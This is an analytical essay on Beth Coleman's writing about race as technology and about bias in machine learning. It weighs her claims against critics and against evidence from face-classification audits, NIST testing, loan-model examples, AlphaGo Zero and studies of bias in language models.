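# Beth Coleman on race, algorithmic systems and bias in artificial intelligence

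## The 2009 essay "Race as Technology"

Beth Coleman is a professor at the University of Toronto who studies technology and society and makes art with machine learning. Coleman leads research on AI and society at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society and has been a senior visiting researcher with Google Brain and Responsible AI. The university's staff profile, *Beth Coleman*, also lists a 2021 Google award for artists who work with machine intelligence and a book in progress on AI as a general-purpose technology.

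This work began with "Race as Technology", an essay about race, film and political speech. It appeared in 2009 in *Camera Obscura*, a journal of feminism and media studies published by Duke University Press, as part of the special issue *Race and/as Technology*. Coleman sets aside the usual dispute over whether race is a biological fact, a cultural one, or a fiction, and asks what people do with race and what it allows them to do. The essay uses the term *race as technology* for its proposal to treat race as a tool with uses and effects rather than as a biological trait.

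### A tool that extends the self

Coleman begins with tools in general and with three thinkers who doubted that a person ends at the skin. The philosopher Bernard Stiegler argued that humans and technology evolved together, so humans were never complete before they had tools. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan described media as extensions of the body and the senses. Her main example comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who described a blind man feeling his way down a street with a cane. Bateson thought it was a mistake to ask whether the man ends at his hand, at the cane's handle or at its tip, because street, cane, hand and brain form one loop, and we can't explain how the man walks if we leave out part of it.

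Coleman compares race to the blind man's cane in Bateson's example. People navigate society partly by race, using their own and other people's to judge where they can go and how strangers are likely to receive them. Race in this sense "adds functionality to the subject, helps form location, and provides information". A cane is not part of its owner's biology, even if the owner depends on it. The comparison therefore moves race away from the genetic definitions that had long dominated the subject and toward what Coleman calls technological agency, the ways devices outside us help us act.

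Most scholars already held that race was a social construct when Coleman's essay appeared. In *Race and/as Technology; or, How to Do Things to Race*, the introduction to the same special issue, the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun (2009) explains why the subject still needed rethinking. After the Second World War, many critics of racism in the humanities had rested their case partly on the scientific view that race had no physical existence. Geneticists then began using racial categories again to trace ancient migrations and assess the risk of disease, and the critics had no reply ready.

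Coleman replies by shifting the question from a scientific judgment to an ethical one. Suppose scientists found a gene for intelligence that was more common in one population than in another. Someone whose only argument against racism was that races do not differ genetically would no longer have a case. In Coleman's view, the important question would still be open, because gene frequencies don't determine how people ought to treat one another. Intelligence already varies within most families, and nobody proposes taking the vote away from the less intelligent members.

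This seems right as an argument about rights. It is less useful for decisions in which facts about bodies properly count, such as the dose of a drug. Judging race by what it does also still requires gathering evidence of its effects.

Coleman also calls race a "levered mechanism". A lever turns a small push into a large movement, and the direction depends on who is pushing. So race can be a trap, which holds a person in place, or a trapdoor, through which a person drops out of sight. Coleman accepts that people can use race for good or evil. This part of the argument draws partly on James Snead, a literary critic who wrote about repetition in Black culture. His work is relevant because people who have to keep repeating something can also change it as they repeat it.

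### The checkpoint in *The Battle of Algiers*

The clearest example comes from *The Battle of Algiers*, Gillo Pontecorvo's 1966 film about the Algerian war of independence. French soldiers have closed off the Casbah, the old Muslim quarter, and stop Algerians who want to leave. Three women in the independence movement take off their veils, change their hair, put on European dresses and carry bombs in their bags to the checkpoints. The soldiers take them for Frenchwomen and let them through, and the women leave the bombs in places where French civilians gather.

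The soldiers cannot see loyalty, so they infer it from things they can see, such as a veil, a haircut or the way a woman carries herself. Colonial rule created this way of looking, and it usually works for the rulers. The women understand it as well as the soldiers do, so they adopt the signs of the other category and pass through the checkpoint where their neighbours were trapped. Their ancestry has not changed. They are using a mechanism that other people made, and it gives them considerable leverage, since changing their clothes and cutting their hair is enough to get them past an army.

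The example is uncomfortable because the women use the agency they gain to kill people in cafés with bombs carried in their bags. It is also useful, because it counts against reading Coleman as saying that race becomes benign once its targets can use it themselves.

Coleman's other, gentler political example is the speech on race that Barack Obama, then a candidate for president, gave in Philadelphia in March 2008 after a scandal over his former pastor's sermons. Obama spoke as the son of a Black father from Kenya and a white mother from Kansas, and declined to disown either the pastor or his white grandmother, who had sometimes repeated racial stereotypes. His ancestry, which opponents might have used to categorize him, let him address both sides. Coleman counts this, too, as putting race to use.

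### Chun and Benjamin on the same phrase

Other scholars have used nearly the same phrase with a different emphasis. For Chun, race has historically been "a tool of subjugation", and much of Chun's introduction is a history of the people it was used against. Chun's account of the segregated railways of the American South, which draws on the historian Grace Elizabeth Hale, is a useful comparison with the scene in Algiers. In the late nineteenth century, trains brought well-dressed Black passengers into first-class carriages, where their clothes and manners contradicted what many white passengers believed about them. Whites responded with segregation, which tied race to where a person could sit, drink or buy. In both cases, dress and movement blurred a racial line. The three women took advantage of this to cross the line, whereas the segregationists restored it by separating people physically.

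Chun shares Coleman's hope to some degree, and writes that the best way to fight racism may be "to make race do different things". But Chun adds that this is not a private decision, and warns against thinking of race as a card that an individual may choose to play. Coleman's examples, a few disguised women and one gifted speaker, come fairly close to treating race that way.

The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to *Race After Technology* (2019), defines race as a technology "designed to separate, stratify, and sanctify" injustice, but acknowledges that people routinely "reimagine and redeploy" it for their own ends. Coleman could agree with the second half of that definition, but Benjamin focuses mostly on the first half, on the laws and machines that sort people and make the sorting look natural. Her account also suggests a different view of Obama, because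 she sees "Black faces in high places" as a regular feature of a society built on white supremacy and argues that the fame of a few Black people can hide what happens to most others.

In *Innovating inequity*, Benjamin (2016) cites Coleman's essay and explicitly disagrees with it. Coleman asks readers to disconnect race from biology, while Benjamin wants to know how present-day science and technology keep producing racial classifications, often in the name of helping people. One of Benjamin's cases, taken from the historian Lundy Braun, is the spirometer, an instrument that measures how well the lungs work. Lung specialists long believed that racial groups differed in lung capacity, and "race correction" became so ordinary that the instrument has a button for it. In 1999, a large insulation maker facing a lawsuit from 15,000 asbestos workers used the same belief to limit the claims, which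 made it harder for Black workers to qualify for compensation.

This is a real difficulty for Coleman, whose proposal concerns how to think about race. A reader can follow the essay and stop thinking of race as biology, but the spirometer still has its button, which applies the old idea whatever anyone in the room thinks. The two positions are nevertheless compatible. Somebody put the button there for a purpose, which is a use of race as a tool, so Coleman's vocabulary covers the case well enough. But the 2009 essay lacks an account of tools that go on working after the people who built them have left, and a critic of automated systems needs one.

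### How much choice is there?

A more basic objection is that "tool" is the wrong word for race, because people don't choose to take it up. In *Race as a technology*, the sociologist Alana Lentin (2022) defines race as a technology for managing human difference whose main goal is to produce and maintain white supremacy. Lentin recognises that racial identity can be a source of resistance and solidarity, but insists that any analysis must start from race as "imposed and thus unwanted".

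Lentin relies on the philosopher Falguni Sheth, whose book *Towards a Political Philosophy of Race* was published the same year as Coleman's essay. In Sheth's account, the state is the user of the technology. Through law and policy, it singles out a group or trait as "unruly", turns it into a racial category and makes that category seem natural. It also conceals how exposed everyone is to its power to do this. In this account, the technology is applied to the people the state has classified, and it is hard to see how they could use it themselves.

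Jones and Jones (2017), in *Race as Technology*, bring the objection to Coleman by name. Holly Jones is a literary scholar and Nicholaos Jones a philosopher, and they take Coleman to be describing race as a prosthesis, something like a cane or an artificial leg. They grant that this picture has a merit. It explains *passing*, in which a member of one racial group gets others to take them for a member of another, because a person can change a prosthesis without changing their body. But they find three faults with it:

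- An amputee is responsible for harm that comes from using an artificial leg. By analogy, members of oppressed races would be responsible for the harms that come with their race, a result that Jones and Jones call morally unacceptable.
- A prosthesis hurts its wearer when it is defective or when the wearer misuses it. School segregation hurt Black children who had misused nothing.
- People can usually take a prosthesis off, and they choose ones that help them. Very few people can pass, and the model gives no reason why passing should be so rare.

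Jones and Jones admit that they have "no decisive objection", and offer a replacement. They suggest that racial hierarchy is an *industrial* technology, like the car. A car exists because of factories, steel and engineers, which they call its grounds. What it can do for a driver depends on roads, fuel and traffic law, which they call its conditions. The grounds of race are the institutions that sort people, and its conditions are the institutions that determine how the sorting harms them. When someone passes as a member of another race, the conditions change while the grounds stay the same. The scene in Algiers fits this well, because colonial society still classes the three women as Algerians even though they are treated as French for a few minutes at the checkpoint.

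The objection about responsibility is weaker than Jones and Jones suppose. Unlike an artificial leg, Coleman's lever has many users, including both the soldier at the checkpoint and the woman in front of him. The comparison doesn't make her responsible for how he uses it. The objection about choice is much harder to answer, because only women who could look French were able to leave the Casbah this way, and everyone else still had to stand in the queue.

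Coleman anticipates part of this. The essay grants that race has a "reality effect", meaning that it has no biological foundation but still determines whom the police stop and where people can live. Declaring the category false doesn't free anyone from those consequences. Coleman also grants that escapes like the one in Algiers are short-lived. The film supports this, since the disguise works only as long as the army relies on looks. After the bombings, the French bring in paratroopers, whose colonel tells his officers that checking papers is useless, and the army turns to torture to learn who belongs to the movement.

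Coleman has good grounds for saying that people subordinated by race sometimes manage to use it, and that a theory of race as domination alone will leave them out. It does not follow that race mainly works this way, or that many people are in a position to use it. On those questions, the historical record supports Chun, Benjamin and Lentin far more strongly.

### From an inherited algorithm to machine learning

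Coleman uses computing as a metaphor, calling race as we know it an "algorithm" inherited from the Enlightenment, when European naturalists such as Carl Linnaeus began to sort humanity into types. An algorithm is a set of instructions for turning an input into a result. Here the input was a person's appearance, and the result was their rank and future. Coleman wants to reprogram this algorithm, from "inheritance (a form of destiny) to insurrection".

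Coleman writes less figuratively about genomics, saying that it has turned race into information. Older racial science relied on the body's visible features, whereas a geneticist compares DNA sequences and may distinguish populations by differences in the frequency of genetic variants, which no one could see in a face. A computer can store, search and sort race in this form. Coleman's 2021 essay, "Technology of the Surround", discusses computers that sort people and things, and following it requires a few terms from machine learning.

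A machine-learning system sets its internal numbers from examples, called its *training data*, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. A *label* is the answer that comes with an example, such as "dog" for a photograph or "loan repaid" for a bank customer's file. A *classifier* is a system that assigns each input to one of a set of categories. The soldiers in Algiers did this by eye. In *supervised learning*, the system adjusts its numbers so that its outputs match the labels in its training data. In *unsupervised learning*, the data have no labels, and the system finds groupings or other structure. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and reward, as when a program plays a game thousands of times and scores points for winning. Textbooks usually list it separately, but Coleman counts it as a kind of unsupervised learning.

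## How image classifiers and their datasets carry racial categories

In the 2009 essay, Coleman called race an algorithm as a figure of speech. *Technology of the Surround* (Coleman, 2021) is about literal algorithms, the ones that decide who sees an advertisement or gets a loan. The essay's Thesis A is that supervised learning "reproduces the society it mirrors". A system trained on labelled examples learns the sorting habits of whoever supplied the labels, and Coleman thinks those habits often come from eugenics or from *homophily*, the grouping of like with like. In Thesis B, Coleman proposes unsupervised learning as an alternative.

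Coleman argues that classification does harm when its categories have a history of exclusion. A system that uses such categories and works as designed will continue that exclusion, even if nobody intends it. Clear categories are useful in other cases, such as when a doctor wants a quick reading of a lung X-ray for pneumonia.

### Telling a white dog from a white wolf

Coleman takes the main example from "Deep Learning", a 2015 review in *Nature* by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three pioneers of modern neural networks. A Samoyed is a large, fluffy white dog that looks a good deal like a white wolf. Training a system to tell them apart goes roughly like this (the scores are invented):

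1. People collect photographs and label each one "Samoyed" or "wolf".
2. The system takes in the pixels of one photograph and calculates a score for each category. Before training, the scores are close to arbitrary. A Samoyed might get 0.4 for "Samoyed" and 0.6 for "wolf".
3. A formula measures the error, which is the distance between those scores and the ones the label calls for, here 1 and 0. Squaring the two gaps and adding them gives 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72.
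4. The training program adjusts the system's *weights*, the internal numbers that turn pixels into scores, in the direction that shrinks the error. A large system in 2015 had hundreds of millions of them. The same photograph might now get 0.55 and 0.45, for an error of 0.405.
5. After many rounds, the engineers stop training and choose a threshold. If a new photograph scores above 0.5 for "Samoyed", the system's output is "Samoyed".

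No step in this procedure checks a label against the animal itself. If the people in step 1 had labelled every Samoyed a wolf, step 3 would count the right answer as an error and step 4 would train the system not to give it. This is the best support for Thesis A. The finished system applies a distinction that somebody made beforehand and has, in Coleman's words, no "world view of dogs and their habitats".

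Coleman's account conflates the weights with the threshold by describing the weights as a series of binaries. A weight can take any value, and only the threshold makes the result either/or. The distinction matters in practice because a bank could send every middling score to a person.

A system can also make errors when all its training labels are correct. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin showed this in 2016 by deliberately training a classifier on photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did, and it learned to detect snow. A dataset can therefore cause errors through its labels or through the choice of examples, and these problems need different remedies.

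### Fisher's irises

In Thesis A, Coleman also writes that classification, the practice of indexing features and sorting by them, originated in eugenics. She cites a 1936 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher, "The Use of Multiple Measurements in Taxonomic Problems". Fisher, then professor of eugenics at University College London, published it in the *Annals of Eugenics*, which he edited.

The paper is about flowers. Fisher had four measurements (the length and width of the petals and sepals) for 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, and wanted to combine them into one score that would separate two species as well as possible. He multiplied each measurement by a weight and added up the results:

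score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

He then chose the weights that make D²/S as large as possible, where D is the difference between the average scores of the two species and S measures how much the scores vary within a species. When the ratio is large, the scores form two tight clusters far enough apart to fit a threshold between them. This resembles the dog and wolf problem, but with four weights, which Fisher could find by algebra in one step.

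The connection with eugenics goes beyond the journal's name. Fisher campaigned for eugenic policies, and he opens the paper by noting that, at his suggestion, colleagues had already applied the idea to human jaws and skulls. Skull measurement was a standard tool of racial science.

Even so, "origin" is too strong a word. European naturalists were sorting living things by their features two centuries earlier. Choosing numbers to minimise a squared error goes back at least to 1805, when Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method as a way to calculate the orbits of comets. Neural networks don't use Fisher's formula either. The history is a good reason to ask who chose a system's categories and for what purpose, but only measurement can show whether a particular classifier treats people unequally.

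### Whose faces were in the data

Coleman remarks that systems trained on free internet pictures from a certain era will have been given too many of George W. Bush. The dataset behind the remark is Labeled Faces in the Wild, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007. Of its 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, 530 (4%) show Bush. Colin Powell, his secretary of state, comes second with 236, while 4,069 people appear only once.

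The researchers started with news photographs that other researchers had gathered online, with names taken from the captions, so the collection reflects the interests of news editors in the early 2000s. They then used a face-detection program to find the faces, which left out any face the program missed. Hu Han and Anil Jain estimated in 2014 that the people in the dataset were 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

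Coleman treats this as a training problem, but researchers used Labeled Faces in the Wild mostly to test systems. An unbalanced test is also harmful, because a system can fail on Black women and still get an excellent score if the test includes hardly any.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the other face study Coleman relies on, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru set out to expose such failures. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three European ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden). They labelled each face by gender and by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology, then grouped the skin types into lighter and darker. They ran the photographs through three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. The table gives the share of faces misclassified.

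| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so an error rate of a third is very poor. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time overall, but that average doesn't show the error rates in the first column. Neither skin tone nor sex alone explains the pattern. Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii, did about equally well on darker and lighter men but failed badly on darker women.

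Coleman cites the study as evidence of the "literal invisibility of black bodies" in machine vision. The study shows, more narrowly, that these products often assigned the wrong gender to darker-skinned women. It didn't test face recognition, which means identifying whose face is in a picture.

### What more diverse data can fix

Coleman calls such failures "symptoms not exceptions" of the design, and argues that more diverse training sets will not fix them. Evidence on this point had appeared two years before her essay, when Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the three products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Microsoft's error rate for darker women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to 4.1%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17.0%. Of the two products they added to the audit, Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's 22.5%.

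Microsoft credited both a broader training set and a better classifier, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the data. The companies also knew by then what sort of photographs to expect. But if a company can remove most of a gap in about a year while still using supervised learning, the gap was not inherent in supervised learning. The poor results at Amazon and Kairos suggest that public embarrassment contributed to the improvement.

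Face recognition has improved less evenly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests commercial algorithms on government photographs, and its first big study of differences between groups used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The most important error here is the *false positive*, in which a system matches pictures of two different people. NIST (2019) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and were highest among West African, East African and East Asian people.

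According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, the leading face recognition algorithms are very accurate, but their error rates generally still differ between demographic groups. They produce more false positives for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and the very young. Patrick Grother, who works on these tests, reports in *Face Recognition* (June 2026) that one algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

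NIST attributes the differences in false positives to developers who neither trained their algorithms on diverse data nor trained them to equalise the rates, which counts against Coleman. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* also names under-representation in the training images as a possible cause. Differences between products fit this account. One algorithm gave false alarms about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, while another's rate for every group was within three times its rate for Eastern European women. The database held over three times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances for a false match, but that explains only a small part of the 200-fold gap. Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. NIST also finds that some developers have dealt with the differences since 2019.

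Coleman's claim is therefore too strong as it applies to accuracy. More diverse data probably helps with face recognition because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. An engineer who collects more pictures of Nigerian women also collects more correct labels for them.

### A loan model that copies its labels

Loans are different because the label may record somebody's decision. For example, a bank's officers might have approved 80% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. If 80% of the applicants in each group would repay, the officers have been turning away good customers. The bank trains a model that learns to copy these decisions perfectly. When group B complains that it supplied only 100 of the files, the bank adds 900 more, decided by the same officers.

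| | Group A | Group B, first model | Group B, after more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the training data | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Officers approved | 800 | 50 | 500 |
| Model approves, per 100 new applicants | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Would repay, per 100 new applicants | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Even with the extra data, the model still refuses at least 30 people who would have repaid out of every 100 new applicants from group B. An audit that only compared the model's outputs with its labels would find it 100% accurate for both groups.

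More files would have fixed a different problem, the errors that come from having too few examples. A real model with only 100 examples from group B would probably get many of them wrong, and might depart from the officers' decisions in 15 cases out of 100, compared with 2 out of 100 for group A. With 900 more files, the 15 might also fall to 2, and the model would then reproduce the officers' prejudice more closely.

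Removing applicants' race from the bank's files may not help, since a postcode or a school can give the model nearly the same information. The model would then still use a racial category, even though its data doesn't record one. The bank needs a better label, such as whether the borrower repaid, but it has no repayment records for people it refused and would have to lend to some of them to get any.

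Thesis A is strongest here. Coleman lists loans and job interviews among the things that supervised learning sorts, and the available labels for both are often past decisions. Like the spirometer with its race button, a loan model trained on those decisions would keep applying the loan officers' judgment after they had all retired. The 2009 essay left out this kind of case.

### Toward what end?

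Coleman also argues that better data and falling error rates do not answer the ethical question, which the essay phrases as "toward what end is AI being aimed". Until designers aim a system at something else, correcting its data is often just a way of fixing problems after they appear.

Police use of face recognition partly supports this reply. Grother explains that in a traditional police search, an officer submits a picture of a suspect and the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces in a database, say eight, however weak the resemblance. If the suspect isn't in the database, all eight are the wrong people. This is true for every racial group, and equal accuracy across groups would not change it, so whether those eight people are protected depends on what the police do next.

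Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face recognition match, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes his lawsuit, which alleges that the detective failed to verify the match properly even though department policy treats such matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed, holding that the police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

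Osorio's complaint, as ID Tech reports it, is about missing police work and makes no claim about race. Race can enter through the database, though, even when the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. The chance that a search for an absent person produces a false match is roughly

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

where f is the false match rate for a single comparison and N is the number of faces in the database. NIST found false matches much rarer between people from different regions than within a region, so for a rough estimate N can be the number of people from the suspect's own group. Take a false match rate of one in a million for everybody, and a police database with 80,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another. A search for an absent suspect from the first group then produces a false match about 7.7% of the time, compared with 2.0% for the second. If the first group is in the database more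 often because the police used to arrest its members more readily, the old pattern has become a new risk without any fault in the training data.

Coleman is right that equal error rates are not enough to show that a use is fair. But the "how" questions still matter when the end is acceptable. Catching people who pass bad checks is an acceptable goal, but Osorio lacked a detective who would look at where he had been that day. Unequal false match rates also do more harm to whichever group has the higher rate, so reducing them is worth doing even in a system with other faults.

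### Audits and datasheets

Coleman accepts this in practice, and concludes the essay by saying that auditing is still necessary, especially for supervised learning, and that developers must still produce "datasheets for datasets". The phrase is the title of a 2018 proposal by Gebru and six colleagues. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet listing its characteristics and recommended uses. Gebru and her colleagues wanted every dataset to come with written answers to questions such as why its makers created it, whom it includes, how they collected and labelled the examples, and which uses they advise against.

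An early version of the proposal included a sample datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild. A developer could learn from it in a few minutes that the faces came from news photographs and mostly belonged to white men. A datasheet for the imaginary bank would have to state that "approved" meant approved by a loan officer. It wouldn't correct any labels, but the bank could learn from it that another 900 files from the same officers were not worth collecting.

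## The proposal for "wild" AI and the Octavia Butler AI artworks

Audits and datasheets make existing kinds of AI less harmful. In the other half of the 2021 essay, Coleman asks for a different kind of AI, wanting "to make AI more wild, not less". *Wild AI* is Coleman's term for AI that generates new associations instead of reproducing existing categories. It would be a partner that works through problems differently from people. Coleman contrasts this with a prosthetic, which only extends its user. The 2009 essay used a prosthetic, the blind man's cane, as its model for race. By 2021 Coleman distrusts that model because it presupposes a master for the tool to serve, and Western thought has not counted everyone as a master.

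In Thesis B, Coleman identifies unsupervised learning as the route to wildness, because a system trained without labels need not inherit a labeller's categories. Coleman claims only that unsupervised learning has a potential that supervised learning lacks, and accepts that either kind can do harm and that designers still choose the system's inputs and usually judge its outputs.

Clustering, the simplest unsupervised method, already raises a doubt. Suppose a shop wants to split 2,000 customers into two groups by where they live. A common program puts two points on the map at random, assigns each customer to the nearer point, moves each point to the average position of its customers, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group. Suppose also that a river divides the city, and decades of housing discrimination have left 900 white and 100 Black customers on the east bank and 100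 white and 900 Black customers on the west. If the banks are far enough apart, the program will probably put each bank in its own group. One group will then be 90% white and the other 90% Black, although nobody recorded anyone's race.

Coleman writes that in unsupervised learning the system "decides what warrants similarity or dissimilarity". Here the shop decided most of that when it chose to measure distance on a map and asked for two groups. Landlords and lenders had decided the rest years earlier.

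### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Coleman's main example is much more impressive. AlphaGo Zero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory by placing stones. David Silver and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2017, in "Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge". Earlier versions had started by imitating strong human players. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, and learned by playing against itself:

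1. A neural network takes in the position on the board. It gives each move a probability and forecasts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before training, these numbers are close to arbitrary.
2. A search program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, spending more of them on moves that look promising. The share of simulations that each move receives is usually a better guide than the network's first guess.
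3. The program chooses a move according to those shares and plays on until the game ends, when the rules determine the winner.
4. The training program adjusts the network's weights so that its probabilities come closer to the search's shares and its forecast comes closer to the real result.

Leaving out a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the error in step 4 is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

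where z is the result (1 or −1), v is the forecast, π is the share of the search that a move received and p is the probability that the network gave it. If the network forecast 0.2 in a game that the player went on to lose, the first part of the error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. If training shifts the forecast to −0.4, it falls to 0.36.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master, DeepMind's strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11.

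The best evidence for Coleman is a comparison in the same paper with a similar network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. Human beginners learn early about *ladders*, chases that can run across the board, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero mastered them late. It also rediscovered standard corner openings and later came to prefer variations that professionals did not play. The program had made new associations, in Coleman's sense, that worked.

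Coleman also finds wildness in the random moves the program began with, because they suggest a process whose conclusion is not set in advance. This point is weaker, since an untrained dog classifier also gives arbitrary scores.

### Go has a winner

Coleman groups reinforcement learning with unsupervised learning, but AlphaGo Zero, unlike a clustering program, had a right answer to train against at the end of every game. The rules of Go and the search supplied the answers in place of human labellers, and training reduced the error in much the same way as it did for the program that told Samoyeds from wolves. The example therefore shows what a machine can do with answers from a better source than human habit, rather than what it can do without answers.

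Go gives a program unusually clear feedback because its rules define winning, whereas no such rules exist for choosing whom to hire. An employer could reward a hiring program whenever a manager gives a new recruit a good rating after a year, but a prejudiced manager would then pass that prejudice on to the program. Rewarding it for low staff turnover would produce a different program, and somebody would have to justify that choice.

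Self-play also depends on an exact simulation of the whole game, in which losing does no harm. Nobody can simulate a labour market that exactly, and when a bank learns by trial and error, its errors affect real applicants. Coleman's question about where designers aim AI was settled for Go before training began, but it is most of what people disagree about in lending, hiring and policing.

### Tay, GPT-3 and a library of Fanon

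Coleman herself raises the most awkward evidence against Thesis B. Two language systems that the essay classifies as unsupervised, Microsoft's Tay and OpenAI's GPT-3, picked up racism and sexism from the internet "in record time".

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it less than a day later because of its racist posts. Tay is poor evidence about any method of learning, because some users had told it to repeat their words, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack.

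GPT-3, from 2020, is a better test. It learned from about 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, by predicting each next token. Nobody had to label the text, because the token that came next was the correct answer, so many researchers call this *self-supervised* learning. The model's error is smallest when its probabilities match the proportions in the text. If 30 out of 100 sentences that begin in a certain way end in an insult, the model minimizes its training error by giving the insult a probability of 30%. Training a model this way is an unusually clear case of reproducing the past.

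In the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, Tom Brown and other OpenAI researchers gave models of seven sizes prompts such as "The Black man was very" and scored how positive the words in the continuations were. Of the racial groups they tested, the continuations for "Black" scored lowest in five of the seven models.

Coleman replies that the racism comes from a design choice and is not built into the method. Coleman suggests that if GPT-3 had been trained on Frantz Fanon and other anti-colonial writers, "it might speak a different language". Fanon was a psychiatrist from Martinique who joined the Algerian independence movement and wrote about what colonial rule does to the mind.

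The suggestion is plausible, but such a library would be small. Fifty thousand books of 100,000 words each would contain 5 billion words, around 2% of what GPT-3 trained on, so a model trained only on them would probably write less fluently. It would also learn some racist sentences, since Fanon quotes many to critique them.

A more practical method is to train a general model first and then train it further on a small set of chosen texts. Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison tried this at OpenAI in 2021. They wrote 80 short answers to questions on sensitive subjects, including injustice and inequality, and trained GPT-3 further on them. Human raters found that its answers then matched the intended values more closely, with the greatest effect in the largest models. Eighty texts are a tiny amount beside the 300 billion tokens used in GPT-3's original training, yet they changed its answers,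 so Coleman was right that a language model's manner of speaking is not fixed.

But this is a correction, because people wrote down the answers they wanted and trained the system to give similar ones, which is supervised learning. Choosing Fanon over the open web is also a way of fixing the training data, although the same essay argues that more diverse training sets will not fix the problem. In a *Teen Vogue* interview quoted in the Black Research Network's *BRN Director Beth Coleman shares thoughts on inclusivity and AI* (2023), Coleman takes the usual corrective view, complaining of "not enough inclusivity or diversity in how most of the models are trained".

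Later research suggests that corrections of this sort can be shallow. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025) tested eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudice. They adapted a psychology test, asking the models to match each word in a list to one of two groups, for instance pleasant and unpleasant words to "white" or "black". They also asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people, such as who should get which job. The models showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and tended to link Black people with crime and weapons. One model was more likely to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white names for supervisory posts.

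Valentin Hofmann and colleagues had found something similar in *Nature* in 2024, without mentioning race to the models. They presented the same content in African American English and in standard American English and asked the models to judge the speaker. In a hypothetical murder trial where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard American English. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more favourable but had not removed the prejudice against the dialect.

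Both studies tested older models, so their figures may not hold for current ones. They are still evidence against Thesis B, because the most likely source of these associations is the unlabelled text. They also give Coleman some support, since developers' attempts to correct the models had mostly changed how the models answered direct questions. A developer who wanted to follow the Fanon suggestion would have to start much earlier, with the first and largest body of text, and then run tests like these to see whether it had worked.

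### The maroon and the surround

In the essay's second half, Coleman describes AI as a *technology of the surround*, meaning that it is everywhere, hard to govern and without clear borders. Phones, sensors and databases pass information to one another, often about people who take no part in the exchange. Coleman thinks this limits ethics as well as law. Someone can refuse to work on one military contract, for example, but the permissions and data flows around it extend too far for anyone to trace.

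The term "surround" comes from Stefano Harney and Fred Moten, two theorists in Black studies. In *The Undercommons* (2013), they discuss the Hollywood scene in which hostile natives surround settlers in a fort, and they side with the people outside. For them, the surround is the space that the fort doesn't govern.

The *maroon* lives there. Maroons were people who escaped slavery and hid in the swamps, forests or mountains of the Americas, often with others. Coleman takes this figure partly from the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant and makes it the emblem of *black techné*, a Black tradition of skill, art and politics built on escape, improvisation and refusal of fixed categories. Coleman's term uses the Greek word for craft, *techné*. Race as technology, with its trapdoor, is one form of black techné.

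Coleman also draws on Luciana Parisi and Karen Barad. Parisi, a philosopher, describes AI as an alien intelligence, a way of thinking that began with human designers but need not remain their instrument. Barad, a feminist theorist trained in physics, argues that things have no fixed boundaries before they interact. She bases this on Niels Bohr's work on light, which behaves as a wave or as particles depending on the apparatus. Coleman extends this argument to social categories. Physics can't establish anything about race, but the checkpoint in *The Battle of Algiers* illustrates the point without physics, since a woman's category there changed when she changed her clothes.

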